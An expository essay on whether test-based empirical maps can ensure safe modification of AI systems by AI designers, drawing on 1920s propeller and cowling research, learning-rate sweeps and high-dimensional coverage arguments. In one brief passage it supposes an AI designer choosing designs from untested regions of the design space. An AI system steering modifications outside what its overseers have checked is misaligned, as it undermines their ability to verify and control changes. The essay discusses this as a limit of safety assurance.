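# Whether theory-free empirical maps can cover the design space of AI-built systems

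## What is an empirical map of a design space, and what is claimed for it?

Engineers often have to change a device that nobody fully understands. They can build many versions, measure each one, and record how performance changes with the design. An engineer who wants more thrust from a propeller can then look up what a steeper blade did in tests, without a theory of how air flows around it. AI developers treat neural networks in much the same way, and they can hand some of the redesign to an *AI designer*, an AI system that proposes or makes changes to another AI system's architecture, training or code. It therefore matters whether such test records are enough to keep the changes safe.

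The historian of engineering Walter Vincenti defined the method, *parameter variation*, in 1979. As Hansen quotes him in *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, it means measuring how well something performs, over and over, while making planned changes either to the thing itself or to its "conditions of operation". The practice is far older. Greek military engineers used it to tune catapults, and the eighteenth-century engineer John Smeaton applied it to waterwheels and windmills. According to *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)*, he was testing hypotheses as well as looking for the best machine.

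Vincenti's definition covers both the object and its conditions of operation. In the propeller tests that he studied, the experimenters varied the shape of the blades, and they also varied the speed of the airstream and the speed of rotation, as Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, describes. Blade shape belongs to the object. The two speeds belong to the conditions. So the thing that the tests explore is a function of two arguments:

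y = f(d, c)

Here d is a list of *design parameters*, the features the designer can set, c is a list of conditions of use, and y is a list of measured outcomes. The *design space* is the set of all systems the designer can obtain by setting the parameters in d. An *empirical map* is a record, built from tests, of how y changes as d and c change. The engineer never has f itself, only a finite number of tests, each with some measurement noise, and a rule for estimating y between the tested points.

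### A map with fifteen points

A neural network is a formula containing many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. *Training* starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error. For a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Hyperparameters* are settings that must be chosen before training starts. They include the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, and the width, which is the length of the list of numbers the network uses to represent each token internally.

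Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained language models at three widths and five learning rates, using the conventional scheme in which one learning rate applies to all the weights. The losses on text held back from training were these:

| Learning rate | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 3.841 | 3.013 | 2.738 |
| 2⁻⁸ | 3.757 | 2.967 | 2.902 |
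| 2⁻⁶ | 3.706 | 2.987 | 7.247 |
| 2⁻⁴ | 3.879 | 3.383 | 7.477 |
| 2⁻² | 4.030 | 7.403 | 7.314 |

This is a small but complete empirical map. At width 512, raising the learning rate fourfold from 2⁻⁸ barely changes the loss, which goes from 2.967 to 2.987. At width 2048, the same change raises the loss from 2.902 to 7.247. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the probability the model gives the right token, as a geometric average, falls from about 1 in 18 to about 1 in 1,400. The effect of the learning rate therefore depends on the width, which is called an *interaction* between the two design parameters. The best rate falls as the network widens, and at width 2048 it is the lowest in the grid, so a still lower rate might do better.

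Other experiments have found the same drift, but its size varies. In a small image classifier, *Tensor Programs V* (2022) reports that the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold between width 256 and width 8192. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports a threefold shift in its own networks, with a penalty of 1.1 to 8.7 per cent for keeping the small network's rate. The size of the shift depends on the recipe, so an engineer who uses a map made with a different recipe is partly guessing.

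Researchers usually summarize larger maps as formulas. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, charts the best loss over learning rate, width and depth (the number of layers), then fits a power law in which the best learning rate is inversely proportional to depth raised to a power of about 0.46. Similarly, a *scaling law* is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. It often has the form L = E + A/Nᵅ, where L is the loss, N is the number of weights, and E, A and α are fitted constants.

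### Why setting a value differs from observing it

Suppose someone had instead collected fifteen published models and noted the learning rate and loss of each. If developers of large models choose low learning rates, and large models have low losses for other reasons, low rates would go with low losses in this collection even if the rate had no effect. Lingle avoided this problem by setting the rates himself.

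That difference is central to the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) summarises it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. The encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions for an intervention. It must be the only thing that fixes C. It must not affect E by a route that bypasses C, as happens when patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill and not because of what was in it. It must not result from something that affects E by a route that bypasses C. And it must leave the other causes of E as they were.

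Lingle's sweep over learning rates comes close to meeting all four. He chose the rates in advance, and within each column of the table the models share their size, the text, the number of training steps and the random seed (the number from which the computer generates its "random" starting weights). The difference between two cells in a column is therefore a causal effect in Woodward's sense, relative to a stated background:

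effect = y(do(x′), B) − y(do(x), B)

where "do" marks a value that someone set, as opposed to one that someone merely saw. With x = 2⁻⁸ and x′ = 2⁻⁶ the effect is 0.020 against a background of width 512 and 4.345 against a background of width 2048. Woodward calls the questions that such knowledge settles "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and this is the reason for counting a map as knowledge of counterfactual dependence and not just as a table of correlations. I would be rash to lean on the 0.020, though, since a single seed gives no measure of luck.

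 With another training method in the same study, averaging over three seeds changed which rate came out best for the smallest model.

An empirical map can answer questions only about variables that were changed separately. *Dobb* (2026), a paper on a training method, fits a formula for the best learning rate at different model sizes. The fit misses the measured losses by about 0.003, no more than the variation between seeds. But width, depth and the amount of data all grew together in those runs, and *Dobb* notes that the formula cannot attribute the change in the best rate to any one of them. The formula therefore works well along a single line through the design space but does not cover designs off that line. Lingle's "width" also combines several variables, since the wider networks had more attention heads and larger inner layers.

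On Woodward's account, a causal relationship also does not have to hold under all conditions. The force on a spring is proportional to its extension (Hooke's law) until someone pulls it too far and it breaks. The law is "invariant" over a range of interventions and false outside it, but it is still causal knowledge within that range. Causal knowledge also does not require knowing the mechanism. A randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without showing how. Some philosophers think that underlying laws and mechanisms give a better account of what causal claims mean. Woodward (2023) mentions this rival view in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* and leaves it open.

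### Designs, inputs and weights

The design space is easy to confuse with the input space and the weight space. In Lingle's table, the design space has two dimensions, width and learning rate. The *input space* contains everything that a finished network might be given in use. His models took passages of 256 tokens as input, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 tokens would allow 10⁷⁶⁸ different passages. The *weight space* contains every possible setting of the network's weights, which machine-learning papers usually call "parameters". His models had between 4.7 million and 1.2 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary.

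The map's axes are width and learning rate. The designer sets these two numbers and training finds the weights, so the map does not need a billion dimensions to account for a billion weights. If a designer edits the weights directly, however, they become design parameters, and the design space gains all their dimensions. Each loss in the table is an average over many passages, so a network with an excellent loss may still fail badly on a particular passage. Running fifteen thousand tests instead of fifteen would not rule this out if each produced only an average. In the notation above, inputs belong to c, and covering d does not help cover c.

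### Two meanings of "theory-free"

Lingle's table is theory-free in the sense that its user doesn't need to know why the best rate falls with width. *Tensor Programs V* attributes the fall to the conventional scheme, under which the signals inside wide networks blow up during training, but an engineer can pick 2⁻¹⁰ from the last column without knowing this. Hansen similarly describes the engineers who tested engine cowlings in the 1920s as looking for effects first and leaving causes for later. Engineers outside aviation also work this way. Zwart (2022), in *Engineering Laboratory Experiments*, examined more than 250 technical projects and found several types of experiment that test no hypothesis, including some that only determine how variables are related.

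No useful map is "theory-free" in the sense of being free of all assumptions. Zwart defines an experiment as the engineer manipulating the most important inputs of an "assumed underlying mechanism" and controlling whatever else is relevant, so someone has already judged what is important and relevant. Estimating results between tested points takes a further assumption. At width 2048, the loss is 2.902 at a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ and 7.247 at 2⁻⁶. Lingle did not try 2⁻⁷, where a straight line between the two results gives about 5.07, but the loss might equally stay near 2.9 and then jump.

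An engineer can narrow the range of possible losses at 2⁻⁷ by assuming smoothness, for instance that doubling the learning rate never changes the loss by more than some amount K. If K = 3, the loss there must lie between 4.247 and 5.902. The two runs show that K is at least 2.17, since the loss rose by 4.345 over two doublings, but they set no upper limit on K. No finite number of tests can prove a smoothness assumption, though tests can refute it. The *tested region* is therefore the part of the design space where tests, together with a stated assumption such as smoothness, support predictions. The *Dobb* paper, for example, treats the loss as a parabola around the best learning rate and notes that the runs depart from the parabola beyond about two grid steps.

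### The claim

A *safe modification* is a change that keeps every outcome that matters within agreed bounds. Moving from design d to d′ is safe if fⱼ(d′, c) is within the bounds for j, for every relevant outcome j and every condition c that will occur. The claim under test is that a tested map is enough for safe modification, without a theory of the mechanism, if the map covers the changes designers will make, the outcomes that matter and the conditions of use.

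Covering the changes means that every d′ the designer will reach lies in the tested region, and that the predicted outcomes clear the bounds by more than the likely prediction error. Covering the outcomes means that someone measured each of them, or a stand-in with a known relation to it. Lingle's table doesn't meet this requirement for almost any safety purpose, because a model's loss on web text doesn't measure whether the model will help a user make a poison. Covering the conditions means testing under the circumstances in which people will use the system. The cowling engineers also faced this requirement, because the benefit of a cowling depended on the shape of the aeroplane behind it.

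The word "every" makes the claim demanding. On Woodward's reading, a statement about what would happen if a quantity were set somewhere within a range is true only if it holds for every value in that range. At width 512, three tested rates from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻⁶ gave losses below 3.02. Safety requires the much stronger statement that all rates in that range would do so.

The claim is hard to deny as a conditional, because an engineer who already knows every relevant outcome of every design within reach would not need an explanation to stay within the bounds. The disagreement is over whether anyone can have this knowledge about systems that AI designs, and whether they could tell, without a theory, that they had it.

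Critics of the claim have four main objections. The number of tests needed to cover a design space can grow exponentially with the number of design parameters. A small change to a system can have a large effect, so test results for one design may not hold for a similar one. People may use a system in conditions that engineers did not test. An AI designer may choose designs from parts of the space that nobody has tested.

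## What did engineers achieve by testing without theory, and where did it stop working?

Aircraft engineers in the 1920s relied heavily on empirical maps, and two research programmes show how much they could do with this method and where it stopped working. William F. Durand and Everett P. Lesley tested model propellers at Stanford University from 1917. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the predecessor of NASA, began studying cowlings, the metal covers around aircraft engines, in 1926 and continued for about ten years at its Langley laboratory in Virginia. Fred Weick, who led the early cowling work, had learned the method from the propeller tests.

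### Forty-eight propellers

Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* describes the first stage, for which he and Lesley had 48 propellers, each 36 inches across, carved by hand out of sugar pine. The models covered five design parameters, including pitch, which is the distance a propeller would move forward in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. The pitch ratio is the pitch divided by the diameter.

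| Design parameter | Values tested |
|---|---|
| Pitch ratio | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Pitch along the blade | uniform, varying |
| Mean blade width, as a fraction of the radius | 0.15, 0.20 |
| Blade outline | nearly parallel sides, curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | flat, hollow |

Durand tested all 48 combinations of five propeller parameters, one with three values and four with two (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2). For each two-valued parameter, such as blade width or whether the pitch was uniform, this gave him 24 pairs of propellers that differed only in that parameter. Propellers with uniform pitch absorbed slightly more power than those with varying pitch in 13 pairs, about the same in nine and slightly less in two. Blades with a hollow driving face absorbed between 11 and 35 per cent more power than flat ones, and the difference was larger for narrow blades than for wide ones. Because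 of this interaction, a designer who had tested hollow faces only on wide blades would have underestimated their effect on narrow ones.

The tests used only two values of most parameters, so they could not reveal a peak or a dip in between. Durand noted that a non-uniform pitch might prove more efficient than a uniform one.

### The theory inside the map

Full-size propellers were often eight feet across or more, so designers needed a rule, called a law of similitude, for scaling up the results from three-foot models. Durand counted about fifteen variables that could affect a propeller's thrust, including the shape of the blades, the stiffness of the wood, the viscosity of the air, and the speeds of advance and rotation.

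He shortened this list in two steps. If two propellers have exactly the same shape, a single length, such as the diameter, is enough to describe all their dimensions. And because a physical law cannot depend on whether someone measures in feet or metres, the remaining variables can matter only through combinations whose units cancel. If both propellers also have the same surface finish and meet equally turbulent air, the thrust T is

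T = ρD²V² × φ(V/ND, μ/ρVD, U/V, E/ρ′V², ρ′/ρ)

Here ρ is the density of the air, D the diameter, V the forward speed, N the number of turns per second, μ the viscosity of the air and U the speed of sound. E and ρ′ are the stiffness and density of the blade. Engineers have to find the function φ by testing, because this reasoning does not determine it.

A small model and a full-size propeller can't match on all five combinations. In the same air, matching μ/ρVD requires the smaller propeller to move faster, while matching U/V requires it to move at the same speed. Durand concluded that the only way to match everything was to make the two propellers identical. He therefore left out viscosity, on the grounds that the flow around a propeller is very turbulent. He also left out compressibility and the bending of the blades, because experiments suggested that their effects were usually small. That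 left

T = ρD²V² × φ(V/ND)

V/ND is the distance the propeller advances in one turn, measured in diameters. For a given shape, it determines the angle at which the oncoming air meets the blade. One curve per shape now covers all combinations of size, speed, rotation rate and air density. A grid with ten values of each would take 10,000 tests for each shape.

In one example, Durand used the curves for model No. 1 to calculate the performance of an eight-foot propeller of the same shape, turning 20 times a second and flying at 72 miles per hour (105.6 feet per second), 3,000 feet up. V/ND was 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66, and from the curves at that value he calculated a thrust of 347 pounds, a power of 89.5 horsepower and an efficiency of 74 per cent. The curves also showed that the best design depended on the conditions of use. Propellers with higher pitch ratios were more efficient over most of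 the range, but those with lower pitch ratios were more efficient at very small values of V/ND.

The map is theory-free about the mechanism, because this calculation doesn't explain how a blade produces thrust. But the map contains a theory of which variables can matter and in what combinations. Without that theory, the model tests would have been little use for designing a full-size propeller.

Durand did not think reasoning alone could justify the rule. Even assuming identical shape causes difficulties, because an exact enlargement of a blade would also enlarge its surface roughness. He tested the rule on four similar propellers between 30 and 48 inches across and found nearly the same curve for all of them. He also called for more comparisons between models and full-size propellers.

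### How large were the errors?

In 1924 Lesley tested five full-size propellers on a VE-7 aeroplane at Langley, and Durand tested models of them at Stanford. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight with Wind Tunnel Model* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) describes how they calculated the thrust in flight, which they did not measure directly. They first found the drag at each speed by gliding the aeroplane with the propeller turning just fast enough to produce almost no thrust. They then calculated the thrust in a powered climb by adding the drag to the part of the weight that pulled back along the flight path. They determined the power from a calibration of the engine on a test stand.

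Thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than in the model tests, averaging about 8 per cent higher. Efficiency depends on the ratio of thrust to power, so the two differences largely cancelled out and the efficiencies were close.

Measurement error may account for part of the gap. The engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power during the flights, and an error of half a degree in the flight path could change the thrust by as much as 17 pounds, which was sometimes 4 per cent of the total. But Durand and Lesley thought the difference was too large and too consistent to be accidental. A few later model tests gave somewhat higher thrust, which narrowed the gap but did not resolve the question. The effects Durand left out of his rule could also have contributed, and the flights gave no way to separate these from measurement error.

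A propeller's efficiency also depended on the aeroplane behind it. When Durand placed a model of the VE-7's nose and wings there, efficiency in the working range fell by 3 to 5 per cent. The loss seemed to be greater for narrow blades and high pitch ratios.

Designers could also try to calculate a propeller's performance from airfoil theory, which treats each blade as a row of small wings. They look up each section's lift and drag in wind-tunnel tests of wing shapes, work out the angle at which the air meets it, and add up the forces along the blade. Durand and Lesley, in *Comparison of Model Propeller Tests with Airfoil Theory*, did this for 80 model propellers they had already tested. For 300 calculated values within the usual working range, the power differed from the measured power by 7.6 per cent on average, and the efficiency by 3.2 percentage points. The calculated power was too low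 in 153 cases and too high in 147.

The theory's average error of 7.6 per cent was harder for a designer to correct than the 8 per cent gap between the model and flight results. The flight results were consistently higher, so a designer could add about 8 per cent to a model result, at least for propellers and aeroplanes like those tested. The theory's errors went both ways. It tended to underestimate power for narrow blades and overestimate it for wide ones, but Durand and Lesley found no correction that worked throughout.

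This tested the theory in its crudest form, though. The engineers had deliberately left out several uncertain corrections, including one for the way air speeds up before it reaches the propeller, hoping that a simple empirical adjustment would replace them. The data on wing shapes were also unreliable. When the engineers repeated some calculations with data from a second laboratory, taken at the same air speed, the calculated power changed by about 7.5 per cent, roughly as much as theory and test disagreed.

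The wing data also contained sudden jumps. At 30 miles per hour, a slight change in the angle of a thick section could make its lift fall and its drag rise sharply. Engineers at Langley tested five of the sections again at 67 miles per hour. The jumps disappeared in four of them, but a new one appeared in the fifth. The measurements on whole propellers followed smooth curves, and Durand and Lesley thought such jumps were unlikely on propellers because the blades move through the air much faster.

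The propeller map succeeded under favourable conditions. Durand and Lesley had only five parameters to vary in the first series, and propeller performance changed smoothly with them at the speeds tested. Similitude let them apply results from model propellers to full-size ones, and the flights gave them an independent check on that scaling.

### Ten cowlings

Weick worked on cowlings for the radial engine, whose cylinders stand out around the crankshaft like spokes. The air flowing past the cylinders cooled them but also caused a lot of drag. At a NACA conference in 1926, someone asked whether a cowling could extend over the cylinders without interfering too much with the cooling. To find out, Weick planned to test ten shapes, which Hansen describes as ranging from a bare engine to a completely enclosed one. Weick included the enclosed engine, even though enclosing it seemed to rule out air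 cooling, because he wanted to test well beyond the range of immediate interest.

The team modified each cowling until the engine cooled about as well as it did uncovered, and only then measured the drag. With the first complete cowling, some cylinders got much too hot. The engineers changed the openings and added baffles, plates that steer air over the hottest parts, until the engine cooled satisfactorily. In this form the complete cowling, No. 10, reduced drag 2.6 times as much as the best conventional cowling, which left the tops of the cylinders exposed.

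Cowling No. 10 raised the speed of a Curtiss Hawk from 118 to 137 miles per hour. The power needed to overcome drag grows roughly with the cube of speed, so if the engine's power and the propeller's efficiency stayed the same, the aeroplane had about 36 per cent less drag at any given speed. The cowling also raised the speed of a Lockheed Air Express from 157 to 177 miles per hour.

The gain varied between aeroplanes, however. When Weick's team mounted the complete cowling on a smaller fuselage with an open cockpit, its advantage over a conventional cowling was more than twice as large as on the original cabin fuselage. Engineers had to fit the cowling to each aeroplane, so Hansen describes it as a design process more than a standard part.

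### The Fokker's wing engines

Early in 1929, engineers at Langley put NACA cowlings on a Fokker trimotor, which had one engine in the nose and one under each wing. The nose cowling gave about the improvement they expected, but the wing cowlings gave none. This surprised Weick, because in wind-tunnel tests a cowling had helped more on a nacelle (a separate engine housing) than on an engine in front of a large fuselage.

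The earlier tests had not varied the position of the nacelle relative to the wing. On the Fokker, the nacelles hung slightly below the wing, and the gap widened so much towards the rear that the air could not follow the surfaces smoothly. The engineers tried filling the gap, but it helped only a little. Weick then had models tested with the nacelle in 21 positions above, below and within the front edge of the wing.

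The best position for the engine was directly in line with the wing, with the propeller well ahead of it. An uncowled engine there reduced the wing's maximum lift, whereas a cowled one could increase it. After 1932, nearly all American transport aircraft and bombers had their engines in roughly this position.

The effect of the cowling depended on the background (B in the notation of the first section), which had changed. More testing could solve the problem because the engineers had identified the missing parameter, the nacelle's position, and could easily vary it. But they began to suspect it only after disappointing speed trials, not from the earlier results. A disappointing speed trial does little harm, but to modify a system safely, engineers must discover such an interaction before it affects an outcome that matters.

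### The impasse of 1931 to 1934

In the early 1930s many manufacturers adopted the cowling as standard equipment, and some had trouble with it. New engines with one row of cylinders behind another raised further cooling problems. Langley responded with a larger programme of tests. It varied the cooling fins on the cylinders, used small models to look for better cowling shapes, and planned to check the results at full scale.

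The full-scale tests, which began in 1933, soon ran into trouble. The tunnel reached only 100 miles per hour, fast enough to simulate a climb but not level flight at full speed. The baffles fitted too loosely for the researchers to work with them properly. Nobody at the laboratory could explain some anomalies in the drag measurements. Hansen quotes a 1934 engineering article on the general suspicion that "something mysterious or unpredictable" determined how well a cowling worked.

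A faster tunnel and tighter baffles would have solved two of these problems without any new theory, so the impasse is weaker evidence against pure testing than it first appears. The unexplained drag is the main evidence that engineers needed analysis.

Theodore Theodorsen, an engineer and physicist who headed Langley's small Physical Research Division, had criticised the laboratory's reliance on testing before the trouble with the cowling tests. In a 1931 report on wing sections, he wrote that a science can advance "on a purely empirical basis" only for so long. He thought that theory arranges and simplifies known facts, and that engineers can do without it while the facts are few and obvious. As the facts multiply, he argued, laboratories tend to produce more test results than theorists can digest or industry can apply. His argument is that a large number of results is hard to use, and it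 gives no reason to think the results themselves are wrong.

When Theodorsen reviewed a draft report on the full-scale cowling tests, he suggested that the blunt rear of the nacelle probably caused the anomalies. He proposed a new investigation, and the laboratory moved most of the cowling work to his division. His team still tested extensively. They had more than a dozen nose shapes, about a dozen skirts for the rear of the cowling, six propellers and two sizes of nacelle, which gave about 1,700 possible combinations.

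The main change was in what they measured. Earlier teams had concentrated on the total drag and the temperature of the engine. Theodorsen's team used a dummy engine with one electrically heated cylinder, and they measured the air pressure both outside and inside the cowling. This let them analyse two sources of drag separately:

total drag = external drag + internal drag

External drag comes from the air flowing around the cowling, and internal drag from the air passing through it to cool the engine. The cowling's shape had little effect on external drag, and Theodorsen's designs produced no less of it than the old ones. But the early cowlings had kept engines cool by letting through far more air than necessary, which caused high internal drag. The new designs reduced this airflow with tight baffles and small exits, so their total drag was much lower.

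On the Fokker, the engineers needed results for one more design parameter, and they got them by testing 21 more positions. In the later case they already had many results, but they could not tell from total drag which part of the flow caused it. More tests of baffles and exits might eventually have led to the same designs without Theodorsen's analysis. In fact, engineers at the aircraft company Vought had independently concluded that the early cowlings let through too much air.

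Theodorsen's programme also showed that a well-designed cowling could keep an engine cooler than having no cowling at all. Weick's team had aimed only to match the cooling of a bare engine, and had stopped modifying each cowling when it came close.

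## How many tests does it take to cover a design space?

Durand could test every combination of his settings for five propeller parameters because there were only 48. A sixth parameter with two values would have required carving another 48 propellers. AI developers set far more than five parameters, so whether a map can cover their designs depends on how quickly the number of tests grows as parameters are added and on which assumptions slow that growth.

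### The cost of a grid

If we rescale each of the d design parameters to run from 0 to 1, the design space is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. We define the distance between two designs as the largest difference in any one parameter, and we assume that the outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance. An engineer wants to predict the outcome of any design to within e.

One way is to divide the cube into small cubes with sides of length 2e/L and test the design at the centre of each. Every design is then at most e/L from a tested one, so its outcome differs from the tested outcome by at most L × e/L = e. Each side of the large cube has room for L/2e small ones, so the number of tests is

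N = (L/2e)ᵈ

With L = 1 and e = 0.1, the engineer needs five values of each parameter:

| Design parameters | Tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |

The *covering number* of a space is the smallest number of regions of a given width needed to cover it. Halving that width doubles the number of values to test per parameter, so covering a space with ten parameters takes 1,024 times as many tests.

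Choosing the tests more carefully can't guarantee the same accuracy with fewer of them. Each test covers a small cube of volume (2e/L)ᵈ, so with fewer than N tests some design lies further than e/L from all of them. If every test gives an outcome of 0, that design's outcome could still be slightly above e or slightly below −e without violating the smoothness assumption, and no single prediction is within e of both. Using earlier results to choose each test doesn't help, because results that are all 0 provide no information about where to test next.

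This is a worst case, and a stronger assumption reduces the number of tests needed. If the slope of the response also changes slowly, a straight line drawn between two tests has an error proportional to the square of the gap between them. Halving e then takes about 1.4 times as many values per parameter. With ten parameters, that means 32 times as many tests, rather than 1,024 times as many. The number of tests on a grid still grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If the outcome can jump between neighbouring designs, no finite L exists and the calculation gives no guarantee.

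### Inside and outside the tested designs

Engineers tend to trust interpolation (predicting between tests) more than extrapolation (predicting beyond them). With many parameters, "between" is usually defined using the *convex hull* of the tested points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, count a prediction as interpolation if the new point lies inside the hull of the old ones or on its boundary. They argue that this almost never happens above about 100 dimensions.

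A new point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every old point in at least one direction, and there are more such directions to consider in higher dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives another explanation, which is that volume concentrates near the boundary of a high-dimensional shape. Removing the outer tenth of a disc's radius leaves 81 per cent of its area, while doing the same to a 100-dimensional ball leaves 0.003 per cent of its volume.

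Balestriero and colleagues quote a theorem about points scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point becomes almost certain to fall inside the hull of the old points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and outside it if there are fewer. At d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

They found the same pattern with photographs and handwritten digits. A trained image classifier represented each picture by 512 numbers, and they checked how many new pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures when they kept only some of those numbers. With ten numbers, 90 to 95 per cent of new pictures fell inside, depending on the collection. The share dropped to between 21 and 52 per cent with 20 numbers, and to at most 14 per cent with 30. The same geometry applies to a list of hyperparameters, although pictures are inputs rather than designs.

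Image classifiers do well on pictures outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside it is a poor guide to whether a model will generalise. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed part of their result. He found that the activity in a network's last hidden layer effectively varies in only a few dimensions, and that most new samples lie inside the hull in this smaller space. But he agreed that the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion for generalisation. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, though its extent is limited.

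The grid calculation shows that the guaranteed accuracy of a prediction depends on L and the distance to the nearest tested design, not on whether the design lies inside the hull of the tested ones. Testing all 1,024 corners of a ten-dimensional cube puts every possible design inside the hull. But the design at the centre is still half a unit from every corner, so with L = 1 the prediction there may be wrong by as much as 0.5. A design just outside the hull but only 0.01 from a tested one can be predicted to within 0.01. Lingle's untested learning rate of 2⁻⁷ at width 2048 also lay between two tests, but that did little to narrow the range of its possible loss.

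### When few parameters matter

The formula (L/2e)ᵈ treats every parameter as equally important. If the outcome changes noticeably in only k directions, the engineer needs about (L/2e)ᵏ tests, and k is the *effective dimension*. When L/2e is 5, a space with ten parameters and an effective dimension of two takes about 25 tests instead of nearly ten million. A direction can combine several parameters. Durand's V/ND, for example, combined speed, rotation and diameter into one variable, although finding it required an argument from physics.

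An engineer who doesn't know which parameters matter can choose settings at random. A grid of 128 runs over seven parameters has only two values of each, including the learning rate, whereas 128 random runs include 128 different learning rates. If the learning rate is the only parameter that matters, the random runs provide a detailed map of its effect.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, used random search to study how this works out for language models. They trained models of seven sizes, from about 4 million to 268 million weights, and varied seven hyperparameters:

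- the learning rate
- the batch size, which is how much text the network processes before each change to its weights
- the length of the warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its full value
- the weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero
- two settings for how training averages over past steps
- one setting for how the network encodes the positions of words

The experiments covered between 826 and 934 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, 128 at each of the next two, and 64 at the largest. Even 934 runs is far fewer than the 2,187 needed for a grid with three values per hyperparameter.

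They then fitted a scaling law to the best losses of the four smallest sizes and compared its predictions with the results for the larger models. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 16, it was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. A scaling law describes the best loss that a model of each size can reach, and the best of four random attempts is often far from it. Other choices mattered less. How the researchers counted a model's weights made little difference. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training greatly improved the law, but the law was already recognisable without it.

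Tuning became easier as the models grew. Lourie and colleagues measured loss in bits per character of text. At 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came within 0.1 bits of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. To be 95 per cent sure of finding a configuration this good, an engineer therefore needs 37 runs at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. But 0.1 bits is a loose standard. The scaling law's typical error on the largest model was about 0.0045 bits, which helps explain why fitting it took hundreds of runs per size.

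The number of hyperparameters that mattered also fell. Near the best configuration, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. To stay within a small amount δ of the best loss, a configuration must therefore lie within a distance proportional to √δ in each direction that matters. If γ directions matter, the share of configurations that qualify is proportional to δ^(γ/2). Lourie and colleagues call γ the effective number of hyperparameters and estimate it from the spread of losses in a random search. After M runs, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible one is proportional to

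M^(−2/γ)

Halving the gap takes about 11 times as many runs if all seven hyperparameters matter, and 1.4 times as many if only one does.

In their experiments, γ fell towards one as the models grew, while the amount of training data had less effect on it. The fitting procedure did not allow values below one, so this result may partly reflect that limit. The estimate also describes only the best 7 to 12 per cent of configurations at the four smallest sizes, and up to the best half at the largest.

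### A good formula for the best designs only

Lourie and colleagues also tried to build something closer to a full map. They wanted a formula that would predict the loss of any reasonably good configuration at any size, including configurations that were not the best. They combined the scaling law with a quadratic bowl around the best settings, and tried letting the bottom of the bowl move with model size, letting its steepness change, or both. They also tried a small neural network. The typical errors on the largest model, taken as the square roots of the mean squared errors they report, were these:

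| Formula | Typical error, bits per character |
|---|---|
| Scaling law, predicting only the best loss | 0.004 |
| Model size and data alone, ignoring the hyperparameters | 0.14 |
| Bowl that stays the same at all sizes | 0.10 |
| Bowl whose bottom moves | 0.08 |
| Bowl whose steepness changes | 0.10 |
| Bowl that does both | 0.10 |
| Neural network | 0.12 |

None of these formulas succeeded consistently, and their ranking depended on details of the fitting. The scaling law has an easier task, since it has to predict only the best run for each model size and amount of data, while the others must predict every configuration in the better part of the search. Even so, after thousands of runs on small models, the researchers had an accurate formula for the best designs but not for the designs around them. That is enough for someone who wants a low loss, particularly as larger models are easier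 to tune, but not for an engineer who wants to know what happens when a setting moves away from its best value.

Lingle's table appears to contradict the finding that larger models are less sensitive. His five learning rates gave similar losses at width 128, but at width 2048 three of them did far worse than the best. This is probably partly because his lowest rate was about 0.001, while Lourie and colleagues went down to 0.00001, so his grid may have missed most of the rates that suit wide networks. The two results also measure different things, since the share of near-best settings can grow while the bad settings get worse, and the bad settings matter more for making a modification safely.

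The drop in sensitivity also depends on the rest of the design. *Normalization layers* rescale the signals inside a network, and can go before or after its main processing steps. Most of the models in the study had them before. When Lourie and colleagues moved them after, good configurations became only slightly more common as the models grew, and many runs still clustered around a worse loss. This version was harder to tune, so they tried about 512 configurations at each of the two smaller sizes, instead of 128. A map that left out the position of these layers would have been misleading about how carefully to set everything else.

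Researchers also have to measure effective dimension separately for each outcome, because a hyperparameter with little effect on loss may have a large effect on another. Lourie and colleagues did find that models with equal loss had similar scores on several multiple-choice tests, but only when the training data stayed the same. A designer who also changes the data can't rely on this result.

### Eight tests for a million designs

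Software engineers often want to find the designs that fail rather than predict the outcome of every design. Many failures occur when just a few settings coincide, so engineers can look for them with a *covering array*, a list of tests that includes every combination of settings for every small group of parameters. An array of strength 2 covers every pair of parameters, and an array of strength 3 covers every group of three.

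Twenty on/off options give 1,048,576 designs, but eight tests can include every combination of settings for any two options. Every option is off in the first test. Each option is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different set of four for each option. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, enough for all 20 options.

Any two options appear in all four on/off combinations. Both are off in test 1. Each is on in four of the other seven tests, and since four plus four is more than seven, both must be on together at least once. Their two sets of four tests also differ, so each option is on in some test where the other is off.

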